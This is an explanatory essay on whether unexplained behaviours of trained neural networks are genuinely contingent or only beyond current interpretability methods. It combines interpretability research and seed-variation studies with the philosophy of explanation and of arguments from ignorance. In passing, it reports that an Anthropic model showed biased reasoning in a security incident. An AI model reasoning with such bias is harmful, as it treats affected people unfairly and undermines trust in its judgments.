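# Unexplained behaviours of trained models: genuine contingency or limits of current methods

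## What counts as unexplained, necessary and contingent in a trained model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically by repeatedly correcting them against large amounts of data, and the trained network often does things its developers neither asked for nor expected. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for the parts and interactions that produce such behaviour, but they often fail to find them. They might then conclude that the behaviour is contingent, meaning that another training run might not have produced it, or that an explanation exists but their methods are too weak to find it.

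Conversations that a language model holds with itself are an example of unexplained behaviour. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) recounts that Anthropic gave two copies of Claude 4 little more than an open-ended instruction to interact, and observed what it named a "spiritual bliss attractor". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same drift in models from several developers. In that study, a judge model assigned each finished dialogue to one of six ordered phases, and the last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and symbolic compression, counted as the attractor. Four models reached the attractor before the dialogue was half over and did not leave it: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results describe the drift, but nobody has established which parts of the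 networks cause it, or whether a second Claude 4, trained in the same way from a different random start, would show it too.

### Training runs and the parts of a network

Training starts from random weights. It then repeatedly measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of data and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developer chooses the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, data, objective and settings. A random number generator determines the rest, and a number called the random seed fixes its output.

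In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the effects of the training procedure from those of the random seed for BERT, a widely used language model from Google. They trained 25 copies for two million steps each, using the same architecture, text and settings. The copies differed in their randomly drawn starting weights and in the order of the training examples. The researchers point out that a finding about one copy may not hold for the training procedure in general.

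The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model computes its output, through its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. Many artificial neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features rather than treating the single neuron as the unit of study. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over many neurons, that stands for something such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature also uses "feature" for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, and recommends keeping the two apart.

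A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches for features automatically. It learns a large dictionary of patterns φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and rewrites the model's activity h on a given input as an approximate sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which almost all the strengths α are zero. If the method works, a reader can name the few patterns that remain.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a particular computation. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a whole capability, such as comparing two numbers, on a test set. Others trace how features combine to produce one output for one input.

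Researchers use interventions to test whether a proposed feature or circuit does what its discoverers claim. They change a component and watch the output. Ablation removes the component's contribution, patching replaces its activity with activity from a different input, and steering strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern.

An odd behaviour stops seeming odd once researchers find the mechanism behind it. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook use this case in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* to show what knowing the mechanism adds. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture did not explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written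 name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

### Three meanings of "why does it do that?"

The explanation of CLIP's mistake covers mechanism (how these weights turn this input into this output). People can also use the same words to ask about history (how training produced these weights) or repetition (whether another run of the same recipe would also have produced the behaviour).

Other fields have also had to distinguish between kinds of "why" question. The biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this framework to AI systems. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) matches Aristotle's four causes to a network's architecture, its algorithm,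 the optimisation process that produced it and the task it solves. Both schemes separate mechanism from history. Neither has a separate category for what happens when the process is repeated, perhaps because nobody can rerun the evolution of a species, though a developer with enough computing power can repeat a training run.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying the training process. They distinguish the question of why a model gave a certain output from the question of why it developed the behaviour. They think that interpretability research has mostly answered the first question, and that an account of training is worth more to science because it applies to every model the process yields. Such an account can be hard even for the developer to produce. After one of its models showed biased reasoning in a security incident, Anthropic searched the model's training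 for the origin and could not identify a single root cause, though it found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time.

Data attribution is the attempt to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers use the name for two different tasks. One is to estimate how much an example would contribute on average if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained many times. The other is to estimate how much it contributed to a particular model, given the run that produced it. Because data seen late in training has more influence, an example could matter greatly in the actual run and very little on average.

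### Complete accounts and compact ones

A trained network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. In a language model, these operations produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program then picks one at random using those probabilities. The weights, the input and the random draws together determine the output.

A model's output can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so that order belongs among the things to hold fixed. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the program to always take the most probable token, which should have removed chance, but got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's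 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The load on the server affected how many requests it processed together, which changed the order of addition. Because the hardware rounds, a different order can give a different sum. After the engineers rewrote the code so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

With that included, the list of every operation, in order, is a complete causal account of any output, so no output is a brute fact in the sense of having no explanation at all. But the list is of little use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that one could in principle write out a language model as one giant mathematical function, but denies that this would explain what the model does in a specific context. Researchers lack a compact explanation, much shorter than the list of weights and operations,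 that identifies which parts matter and how they interact.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate compactness with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a short set of rules for judging how good a position is, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. A network that plays Go well may have no short description either, although fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether someone will find compact descriptions of such networks or prove that none exist. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders first extracted features from models with billions of weights in 2024. Lillicrap and Kording's low opinion of the available methods is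 therefore dated, but the gap between a complete description and a compact one remains.

How compact an explanation must be depends on who needs it and why. Kästner and Crook treat opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter to a given person's aims, so a behaviour can be explained for an engineer who wants to switch it off but unexplained for a scientist who wants to predict it in new settings. Williams and colleagues likewise doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Calling a behaviour unexplained therefore means that nobody currently has a compact explanation good enough for the purpose at hand. The label describes what people know, so it can change while the network stays the same.

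### Contingency as a probability

Whether a behaviour is necessary or contingent depends on how often it appears when training is repeated. Take a recipe R that leaves the seed open, and let p be the probability that a run of R produces a model with the behaviour. The behaviour is necessary relative to R if p is 1, and contingent relative to R if p is between 0 and 1. If p is 0, R never produces it. Contingency is a matter of degree. A behaviour with p = 0.98 is contingent by this definition but necessary for most practical purposes, while one with p = 0.5 is as unpredictable from the recipe as a coin toss. Philosophers have stronger notions of necessity, which concern what could not have been otherwise under any circumstances.

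The definition fits the statistics that Sellam and colleagues use. They summarise a recipe by its average score over seeds. If a run scores 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it does not, that average is p. The natural estimate of p is the share of runs that show the behaviour. A single model with the behaviour establishes little more than that p is above zero. Even 25 runs out of 25 do not establish p = 1, because a behaviour with p = 0.89 would produce such a streak about one time in twenty. This is why a workable definition of necessity can require the behaviour only in "nearly every" run. The four models that drift into spiritual talk are weaker evidence than they seem, because each is a single run of a different recipe.

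The value of p also depends on how the behaviour is defined. A dialogue counted as reaching the attractor if the judge placed it in either of the last two phases. Counting only the last phase could mean that some models would no longer be classed as showing the behaviour.

Most of all, p depends on how fully one describes the recipe. Suppose that 40 per cent of training runs with an open seed produce a chatbot that habitually ends its answers with a proverb. The training data include a book of proverbs, and the habit appears in 90 per cent of runs where the book happens to fall in the last sixth of training and in 30 per cent of the others (1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.3 = 0.4). If the recipe specifies that the book falls in the last sixth, the habit becomes nearly necessary. If it also specifies the seed, p becomes 1 or 0, although some chance can remain in practice because, as Thinking Machines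 notes, one common training operation can add numbers in whatever order the processor cores finish. A recipe as vague as "a language model trained on English text" covers so many architectures and data sets that p has no definite value until someone decides how much weight to give each.

We can't answer "would it have happened anyway?" until we specify what stays the same. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds treat the details of each seed as noise rather than part of the explanation, usually without saying so. The original BERT shows how awkward the choice of what to keep the same can be. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new versions, but the exact training data were no longer available, so they used a newer collection gathered in the same way. They also changed a few settings. The original scored above all 25 on one language test and below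 all 25 on a question-answering test. This may be due to chance, the changes to the recipe, or both, and it is hard to tell which without more runs of the original recipe.

A behaviour and its mechanism can also have different values of p. Two models that give the same output for every input may compute it in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues stress. For example, every run of a recipe might yield a model that sorts lists correctly, while each sorting method appears in only a third of the models.

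### Two independent distinctions

Whether a behaviour has a known compact explanation is a separate question from whether it recurs across runs, and all four combinations are possible. The examples in the table are invented, and each assumes 20 runs of one recipe.

| | Necessary relative to the recipe | Contingent relative to the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Compact explanation known** | A model closes every bracket it opens. Researchers find a small circuit that counts open brackets. All 20 runs show the behaviour. | An image classifier calls any picture with a red border a stop sign. Researchers find a single feature for red edges that feeds the label. 6 of 20 runs show the behaviour. |
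| **No compact explanation known** | A chess network gives up a knight in a certain kind of position. Nobody can summarise the computation. All 20 runs show the behaviour. | A chatbot starts to rhyme when the subject is drains. A long search of its features finds nothing. 3 of 20 runs show the behaviour. |

Failing to find a mechanism for a behaviour doesn't show that it could easily have been otherwise. The chess network's sacrifice may be forced by the game, so that any network that learns to play well from those data ends up making it, even though the calculation behind it may be as hard to summarise as the value of a position in Go. Nor does finding the mechanism show that the behaviour was necessary. In the red border case, the researchers know exactly how the weights produce the mistake, but most runs of the same training recipe would never have made it. Similarly, the neurons that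 respond to both pictures and words explain CLIP's response to the labelled apple in the model that researchers examined, but they don't show how many other runs would have developed such neurons.

The bottom row also combines two situations that look the same from outside. The chatbot's rhymes may have a compact explanation that the search missed, or they may come from thousands of small influences that no short account could capture. More training runs would make the estimate of 3 in 20 more precise, but they would not show which is the case, because they only measure how often the rhyming appears. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how likely the search was to find a compact explanation if one existed.

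## What philosophers say about explanation, necessity and brute fact

To judge a search for an explanation, we need to know what would count as one. An explanation might have to show that the behaviour had to appear, or only what produced it. Philosophers have argued about this since the seventeenth century, at first by asking whether everything has a reason.

### Leibniz and the principle of sufficient reason

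According to the principle of sufficient reason, every fact has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who named the principle, added in the *Monadology* (1714) that "most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) points out that anyone who accepts the principle without restriction rejects brute facts. For Leibniz, then, an unexplained fact still has a reason, but one that people have not found or never could find.

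Leibniz also believed that some truths are contingent, which was hard to reconcile with his theory of truth. He held that a statement is true when the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". He applied this even to "Caesar crossed the Rubicon", which then seems as necessary as "bachelors are unmarried". He distinguished necessary from contingent truths by the length of their proofs. If we replace the terms of a necessary truth with their definitions, we reach an identity (A is A) in a finite number of steps. With a contingent truth the replacing never ends, and only God sees the connection between subject and predicate. The complete list of a trained network's operations is long but finite, so the lack of a compact explanation doesn't make a behaviour contingent in Leibniz's sense.

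He argued for the principle partly by induction, since many facts are known to have a reason and none is known to lack one. But we would expect that record even if some facts had no reason, because failing to find a reason does not by itself show that there is none. The sample is also biased. *Leibnizian Cosmological Arguments* (Pruss, 2009) defends the principle but makes this criticism of a similar induction in biology, which concludes that evolution explains all the features of organisms because it is known to explain some of them. It is the same mistake to conclude that every behaviour of a network must have a compact explanation because researchers have found several such explanations.

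Émilie du Châtelet offered a better argument in 1740. She was certain that her room was as she had left it, because nobody had entered since. If things could happen for no reason, the furniture could have rearranged itself, and she could not trust even a pair of scales. Pruss similarly argues that objective probabilities come from laws of nature or from the tendencies of things, and that where there is a law or a tendency there is an explanation. A brute fact would therefore have no objective probability, so those who allow brute facts cannot assume that they are rare.

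A chance event is therefore not a brute fact. Pruss finds something closer to one in a puzzle by the philosopher John Norton. A ball rests on the exact top of a dome whose surface drops by (2/3g)r^(3/2) at distance r from the centre, where g is the strength of gravity. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there or to start rolling in any direction without a push, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. The random draws in a training run differ because the developer knows the distribution they come from.

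Some philosophers treat the principle as a rule for inquiry and not as a claim about the world. A single brute fact would refute the claim, but someone following the rule who finds no explanation for a fact keeps looking. As an example of such a search succeeding, Salomon Maimon, writing in the 1790s, cited astronomical facts that the medieval philosopher Maimonides had thought inexplicable and that Newton's system later explained. But the rule has no stopping point, so researchers can't use it to judge when a long failure to find an explanation has become evidence that there is none. Leonhard Euler noticed the opposite problem in some of his contemporaries, who used the principle to conclude that a thing was impossible merely because they did not know what could cause it.

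### Spinoza on contingency as ignorance

Baruch Spinoza went further than Leibniz. In the first note to proposition 33 of part I of the *Ethics* (1677), he says that we call a thing contingent "only because of a defect of our knowledge" (translation quoted in *Spinoza's Possibilities*). Either we do not know whether the thing's nature involves a contradiction, as a square circle's does, or we know that it does not but cannot trace the order of causes that makes the thing exist or prevents it from existing.

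Spinoza uses a triangle as his example of a thing whose existence does not follow from its nature. The definition of a triangle does not settle whether a particular one exists. The reason lies in the rest of physical nature. Melamed and Lin (2023) observe in *Notes to Principle of Sufficient Reason* that such things are still necessitated by their cause. On a common reading, Spinoza's necessitarianism (the view that nothing could have been otherwise) rests on the principle of sufficient reason. If two worlds were possible, nothing could be a sufficient reason for the actual one, because a sufficient reason would have ruled the other out. Some scholars dispute this reading, and a few deny that Spinoza was a necessitarian in this sense.

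Spinoza's claim fits a single training run well. If a recipe gives a chatbot the proverb habit in 40 per cent of runs, someone who says that a particular run "could have gone either way" is reporting ignorance of its details. But an observer who knew every weight in every run would still find the habit in 40 runs out of 100. The habit is therefore contingent relative to the recipe, even if Spinoza was right about everything else.

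David Hume objected to the idea that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. He argued that we can conceive of an object without its cause, so there is no contradiction in its having none. Pruss replies that we can easily picture a brick popping into existence without picturing what made it, but to picture it as having no cause, we would need to rule out every possible kind of cause, including kinds that nobody can imagine. Hume may still be right that uncaused bricks are possible, but the mental picture is poor evidence for it.

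### Van Inwagen's argument that the principle makes every truth necessary

Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that the principle of sufficient reason abolishes contingency altogether. Pruss sets out the argument with five premises, in which a contingent truth is one that could have been false:

1. No necessary truth explains a contingent truth.
2. No contingent truth explains itself.
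3. Whatever explains a conjunction ("p and q and r …") explains each of its parts.
4. Only a truth can explain anything.
5. There is a conjunction C of all contingent truths, and C is itself contingent.

Suppose every truth has an explanation. Then C has one; call it q. By premise 4, q is true. By premise 1, q is not necessary, so it is contingent and belongs to C. By premise 3, q explains every part of C, including q itself, which contradicts premise 2. So either the principle is false or there are no contingent truths to put into C, in which case every truth is necessary.

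The argument is valid, so anyone who defends both the principle and contingency must reject a premise. Pruss rejects the first. He thinks people accept it because they assume that an explanation must entail what it explains, meaning that if the explanation holds, the event must happen. A necessary truth can't entail a contingent one, so under that assumption it can't explain one either.

Scientists ordinarily accept explanations that do not guarantee what they explain. Cream spreads through coffee because random molecular motion makes this very likely, though not certain. The sun's gravity explains why the planets follow roughly elliptical orbits, even though something else might have interfered. Pruss argues that if we add that nothing did interfere, we are in effect saying that the sun's gravity moved the planets in ellipses because it succeeded in moving them in ellipses. That is like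 saying that a man died because he died of being stabbed, when the stabbing alone already explains his death.

This reply preserves a weaker principle than Leibniz's, since Leibniz thought that a sufficient reason entails its result. Pruss accepts this and offers to rename his version the "Principle of Good-Enough Explanation". He also admits that such explanations can seem inferior to deterministic ones.

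Other critics use set theory to reject premise 5. Any collection of truths has more sub-collections than members, so if each sub-collection yields a further truth, no collection can contain every truth. Blado (2024), in *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation*, argues against premise 3, which most philosophers had taken for granted. Suppose Bob's smoking explains the fact that he has cancer and is in pain. His pain might still come from a fall off a trampoline. Blado concludes that something can explain a conjunction without explaining each part. The example is not decisive, because a defender of the premise can answer that if the fall caused the pain, smoking explains only the cancer, not the conjunction.

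Another response is to restrict the principle. William Lane Craig requires an explanation only for the existence of things, either in their own nature or in an external cause, so an arbitrary truth such as C does not need one. A reader whose letter appears in Craig's *Is the Universe an Object and Does It Matter* objects that a similar argument can be made against this version too. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta instead exempts a special class of facts. He suggests that facts about what is essential to a thing are not the sort that have a further ground, just as definitions are not the sort of thing one proves. A chain of explanation can therefore end with such facts without ending in a brute fact.

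None of these replies shows that the principle is true, and anyone who accepts brute facts can agree with van Inwagen. The dispute over premise 1 matters most for unexplained behaviours, because it is about whether explaining something means showing that it had to happen.

### Meillassoux and the absence of reasons

Quentin Meillassoux reached the opposite conclusion to Spinoza. In *After Finitude* (published in French in 2006), he argues that the reason we fail to find is absent from the things themselves. *Metaphysics, Speculation, Correlation* (Meillassoux, 2011) describes the project as making "the ultimate absence of reason for all things" into an absolute, meaning true whether or not anyone thinks it. He holds that only contingency itself is necessary. An interview published by Urbanomic (2021) lists things, processes and even the laws of nature among what he considers contingent.

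Meillassoux begins from what he calls correlationism, the view that we can know things only as they appear to thought, never as they are in themselves. A correlationist is agnostic about whether the world has an ultimate reason. But Meillassoux argues that to resist the idealist claim that nothing could exist without thought, correlationists must admit that their own minds could cease to exist, and that this possibility does not depend on their thinking of it. He concludes that they have accepted at least one absolute, the capacity of things to be otherwise, and that what they took for a limit of knowledge was in fact knowledge of this capacity. He describes the change in a lecture that Moshe quotes in *The Night in which all Dinosaurs wear Nightcaps*: "what I took for human idiocy was truly an intuition".

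The conclusion does not follow, because the word "could" changes meaning during the argument. A mathematician who has not tested a 500-digit number may say that it could be prime and could be composite. She is describing the limits of her knowledge, because whichever the number is, it could not have been the other. Agnostics can likewise resist the idealist by saying that nobody has proved thought to be indispensable, without claiming that reality itself could exist with or without thought. Meillassoux might answer that death differs from arithmetic because people really do die. They do, but their deaths have causes, and the fact that a mind can cease to exist doesn't show that it would cease for no reason, let alone that nothing has a reason.

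Moshe reports a related complaint from Slavoj Žižek, who thinks that Meillassoux moves directly from a notion to a reality, as the ontological argument moves from the concept of God to God's existence. Ray Brassier, who translated *After Finitude* into English, raised a different problem. If everything is contingent, then so is the thought that everything is contingent, and it is unclear how that thought could express a necessary truth. Meillassoux replied that we should separate what the principle refers to from the fact that somebody thinks it. This seems a fair answer, since "1 + 1 = 2" can be necessary even though the act of writing it down is contingent. But it only protects the principle from refuting itself and gives no reason to believe it.

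Even if Meillassoux were right, his conclusion would not help anyone decide which behaviours of a network lack an explanation, because it applies to everything equally. A chatbot's unexplained rhymes, the well-understood circuit that counts open brackets and the laws of physics that govern the processor would all lack an ultimate reason, whether or not researchers had tried and failed to explain them.

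### Hempel, Salmon and a case of paresis

Twentieth-century philosophers of science mostly set aside ultimate reasons and asked what makes a good explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent discussion begins with the deductive-nomological model, and Carl Hempel gave the most detailed and influential statement of it. In this model, an explanation deduces the event from the particular circumstances and at least one law of nature. For example, a copper rod lengthened because someone heated it and copper expands when heated. For probabilistic laws, Hempel allowed a looser form in which the premises make the event very likely. In both forms, an explanation shows that we should have expected what happened.

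Having good reason to expect something is not enough to explain it. If the sun stands at 45 degrees and a flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long, we can validly deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. But the shadow does not explain the height, because the deduction runs from effect to cause.

Some explanations also don't make the event they explain likely. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. Michael Scriven used this example against Hempel in 1959. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have untreated syphilis, and 250 of them develop paresis (philosophers usually assume a quarter). The family of one of the 250, a man called Jones, asks why he fell ill.

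Hempel's model does not explain why Jones developed paresis. Jones had untreated syphilis, but the probability of paresis given untreated syphilis is 0.25, so the sensible prediction was that he would not develop it. Hempel accepted this consequence and compared the case to a lottery, in which only people who buy a ticket can win, but buying a ticket does not explain why somebody won.

In 1971, Wesley Salmon judged whether a fact helps explain an event by how much it changes the event's probability, not by how high that probability ends up. The probability of paresis is 0.0025 in the whole population, 0.25 among people with untreated syphilis, and zero among everyone else. Untreated syphilis makes paresis a hundred times as probable as it is in the whole population, so it belongs in the explanation even though Jones was more likely not to develop paresis.

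Salmon also required the comparison group to be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant factor divides it. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 infected people carry a certain gene, and that paresis develops in 70 per cent of carriers (175 people) but only 10 per cent of the rest (75 people). Then "he had untreated syphilis" was only part of the explanation, and the family should also hear whether Jones was a carrier. If no such factor exists, no further search will improve on the probability of 0.25.

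Jones's neighbour Smith had the same infection but never developed paresis. If the group is homogeneous, the same facts explain both outcomes. Salmon accepted this odd consequence as unavoidable if chance events are to be explained at all. Pruss gives a similar example, in which a chemical causes cancer in 12 per cent of those exposed, with type A in 60 per cent of these cases and type B in 40 per cent. The same statistics explain one patient's type A and another's type B, although a given exposed person had only about a 7 per cent chance of type A and a 5 per cent chance of type B.

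Differences in probability are still not enough. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon therefore also required causal processes and interactions that connect the explaining facts to the event. For Jones, these would run from the original infection to the damage in his brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts Hempel's theory, which deals only with logical form, with Salmon's, which depends on the real processes behind the event.

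### The decay of an atom

Medical examples may be inconclusive, because Jones may have differed from Smith in some way that doctors have not discovered, and a full explanation would then make his illness certain. Radioactive decay is harder to doubt on these grounds, because standard quantum mechanics leaves no hidden difference to discover. Some rival interpretations restore determinism, however, so the absence of a hidden difference is part of the usual reading of the theory and not a proven fact about nature.

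Peter Railton worked through this example in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978). A nucleus of uranium-238 emits a particle. Physical theory describes how the particle can escape from the nucleus, and from this we can derive the probability that the nucleus decays within a time t:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is a constant that measures how quickly uranium-238 decays. We then add that this particular object was a nucleus of uranium-238, undisturbed by outside radiation, and deduce that it had probability p of decaying in the period. Finally we note, as a remark outside the deduction, that it did decay.

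A nucleus with a half-life of about 4.5 billion years has roughly a one in six and a half billion chance of decaying in a given year. Railton accepts so small a probability, because on his account the law and the mechanism that produce the chance explain the decay. The case is a problem for Hempel, who requires a high probability. Over five half-lives, about 22 billion years, the probability of decay is 1 − 1/32, or almost 97 per cent. A nucleus that decays this year also decays within the next 22 billion years. Hempel's rule would therefore let us explain the event described as a decay within 22 billion years, but not the same event described as a decay this year.

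Railton's explanation doesn't tell us why the nucleus decayed this year rather than next, and on the standard reading of the theory, nothing in the world determines this. Some philosophers conclude that such theories explain only the chance of an event, not the event itself. Others reply that we have explained the decay, but not why it happened at one time rather than another. On either view, the brute part is small and sharply defined. In training, by contrast, if one seed produces a rhyming chatbot and another does not, the difference has a cause, even when nobody can say how it worked.

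### Interventions, mechanisms and mathematical necessity

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that we explain an outcome by saying what would have changed it. He tests this with an intervention, which changes one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. Penicillin given in time would have prevented Jones's paresis, so the untreated infection helps to explain it. The shadow does not explain the flagpole's height, because bending the shadow with a mirror would not change that height. The relation between factor and outcome must hold under at least some interventions, but it need not be an exceptionless law. A relation gives a deeper explanation if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened.

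Researchers who ablate, patch or steer parts of a network intervene in this way. In 6 of 20 runs, the image classifier described earlier calls anything with a red border a stop sign. If switching off one feature for red edges removes the mistake and changes nothing else, Woodward would count the feature as an explanation in each model that has it. The 14 runs without the mistake do not weaken that explanation, because they concern how the feature arose.

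In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their main examples is the synapse, where an electrical signal arrives at the end of a nerve cell, the cell releases a chemical, and the chemical acts on the next cell. A biologist explains the transmission by describing these parts and what each does. This description doesn't imply that the next cell had to respond. James Bogen objected to the word "regularly", noting that the cell often fails to release the chemical. A mechanism can therefore work normally and still produce its result only some of the time.

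Marc Lange, by contrast, defends explanations that show an outcome to be inevitable in a stronger sense than any causal law could. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013), he asks why a mother failed to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. She failed because 23 is not divisible by 3. Her skill, the force of gravity and the chemistry of strawberries are irrelevant, since she would have failed under any laws of nature. If such explanations exist, a theory of causation can supply only part of a theory of explanation, as Woodward and Ross acknowledge in *Notes to Scientific Explanation* (2021).

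Lange's account has a version of the flagpole problem, as Craver and Mark Povich pointed out in 2017. Suppose another mother did share her strawberries evenly among three children. It follows with mathematical necessity that she did not start with 23, but the even shares do not explain why she didn't. The explanation may be that the shop sold strawberries in boxes of 24. So even in mathematical cases, necessity is not what makes something an explanation, although some explanations do involve it.

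A network can have limits like the one in the strawberry example. Suppose a language model reads only the last 1,000 tokens of a conversation and has no other memory. It cannot reliably repeat a random code word that appeared only once, 1,500 tokens ago. Neither another training run nor more data would help, because the code word never reaches the network. This explains the failure and shows that it was unavoidable, without anyone having to inspect the weights. The explanation comes from the recipe, which every run shares.

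### What follows for a failed search

Of these accounts, only Hempel's strict model and Lange's mathematical cases require an explanation to make its outcome certain. Salmon, Railton, Woodward and the mechanists all allow a full explanation of something that might not have happened. Researchers can therefore understand a model's behaviour perfectly well without an explanation that shows it had to happen, so finding no explanation of that kind is different from finding no explanation at all.

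They also require different methods. Someone who wants to show that a behaviour was necessary relative to the training recipe has to reason from what all runs share, as in the case of the code word, or repeat the training and count how often the behaviour appears. Examining the internals of one model, however skilfully, cannot show this.

The second finding is harder to establish than it sounds. On Woodward's account, every behaviour of a network that depends on its weights has some explanation, because an engineer can always change enough weights to make the behaviour disappear and then identify which change did it. The explanation may be a list of ten million weights, which is a very poor explanation but still shows what would have altered the behaviour. A failed search is therefore, at most, evidence that no compact explanation exists.

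## When failing to find an explanation is evidence that none exists

Someone who calls a behaviour contingent because nobody can explain it makes two inferences. The first is that no compact explanation exists, because researchers haven't found one. The second is that, without such an explanation, another run of the same training recipe might not have produced the behaviour. Either inference can fail on its own, and different experiments bear on each.

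### The argument from ignorance

Most people accept that a drug is safe if nobody has found side effects, at least when enough trials have looked for them. Inferring absence from a failed search in this way resembles the argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks call a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) discusses a stock example of the fallacy, the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

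Hinton (2018) distinguishes two uses of the label "argument from ignorance". As a deduction, the argument always fails, because a lack of evidence against a claim never proves it. As a defeasible argument, one that further information can overturn, it may be good or bad. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends it as a common and legitimate way to reason. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones.

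The strength of such an argument depends on how complete the search was. Hahn and colleagues take an example from Walton about the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, we can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. They add the example of a staff picnic, where "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming" is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the organiser yet, but much stronger evidence if everyone has.

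If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable, because the probability before the search is a weighted average of the two possible probabilities after it. So the slogan scientists often repeat, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is strictly false. But the drop in probability can be tiny. Suppose biologists look for a fossil intermediate between two living species. If the species share an ancestor, the chance that such a fossil formed and somebody found it is 1 in 1,000. If they don't, no intermediates ever lived. Finding one would show that the species share an ancestor, while finding none favours separate ancestry by a ratio of only 1 to 0.999.

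Evidence can also raise a probability but still leave it low. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, adapt a card example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A careless dealer lets a player see that the next card is red. This doubles the probability that it is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the player would still be foolish to bet on the jack.

### Wykstra's condition

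Stephen Wykstra proposed a test for failed searches in a debate about God and suffering. William Rowe had described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in pain for days before it dies. Rowe argued that because we try and fail to see any good that this suffering serves, there probably is none. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied that we may go from "we see none" to "there appears to be none" only if we can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to us if there were one. He called this condition CORNEA, for "condition of reasonable epistemic access".

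Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Wykstra and Perrine illustrate this condition with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle, sees no viruses on it and prepares to use it. The doctor would have seen none even if they were there. Philosophers still dispute whether people would notice God's reasons for allowing suffering if he had any, but the condition applies to searches of every kind.

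Justin McBrayer objects that ordinary inductive evidence fails the test. A man holds a lottery ticket without knowing whether it is the only one or one of a million. He learns that there are a million and reasonably concludes that he will lose. But he would have learned the same thing in the most similar situation in which he wins. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the condition concerns a conditional probability, not the most similar possible situation. If the man at first thought the two lottery sizes equally likely, then the probability that there were a million tickets, given that he wins, is about one in a million, because a winner would almost certainly have held the only ticket, so his evidence passes the test.

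The probabilistic reading also suits neural networks better. Nobody can say what the most similar network with a compact explanation would look like, but researchers can collect behaviours that have compact explanations and measure the share a method finds. This share is the method's sensitivity, s. Wykstra and Perrine require the evidence to have a probability below 0.5 if the hypothesis is false. Here the evidence is a search that finds nothing and the hypothesis is that no compact explanation exists, so the method must miss fewer than half of the explanations that exist, which means s must be above 0.5.

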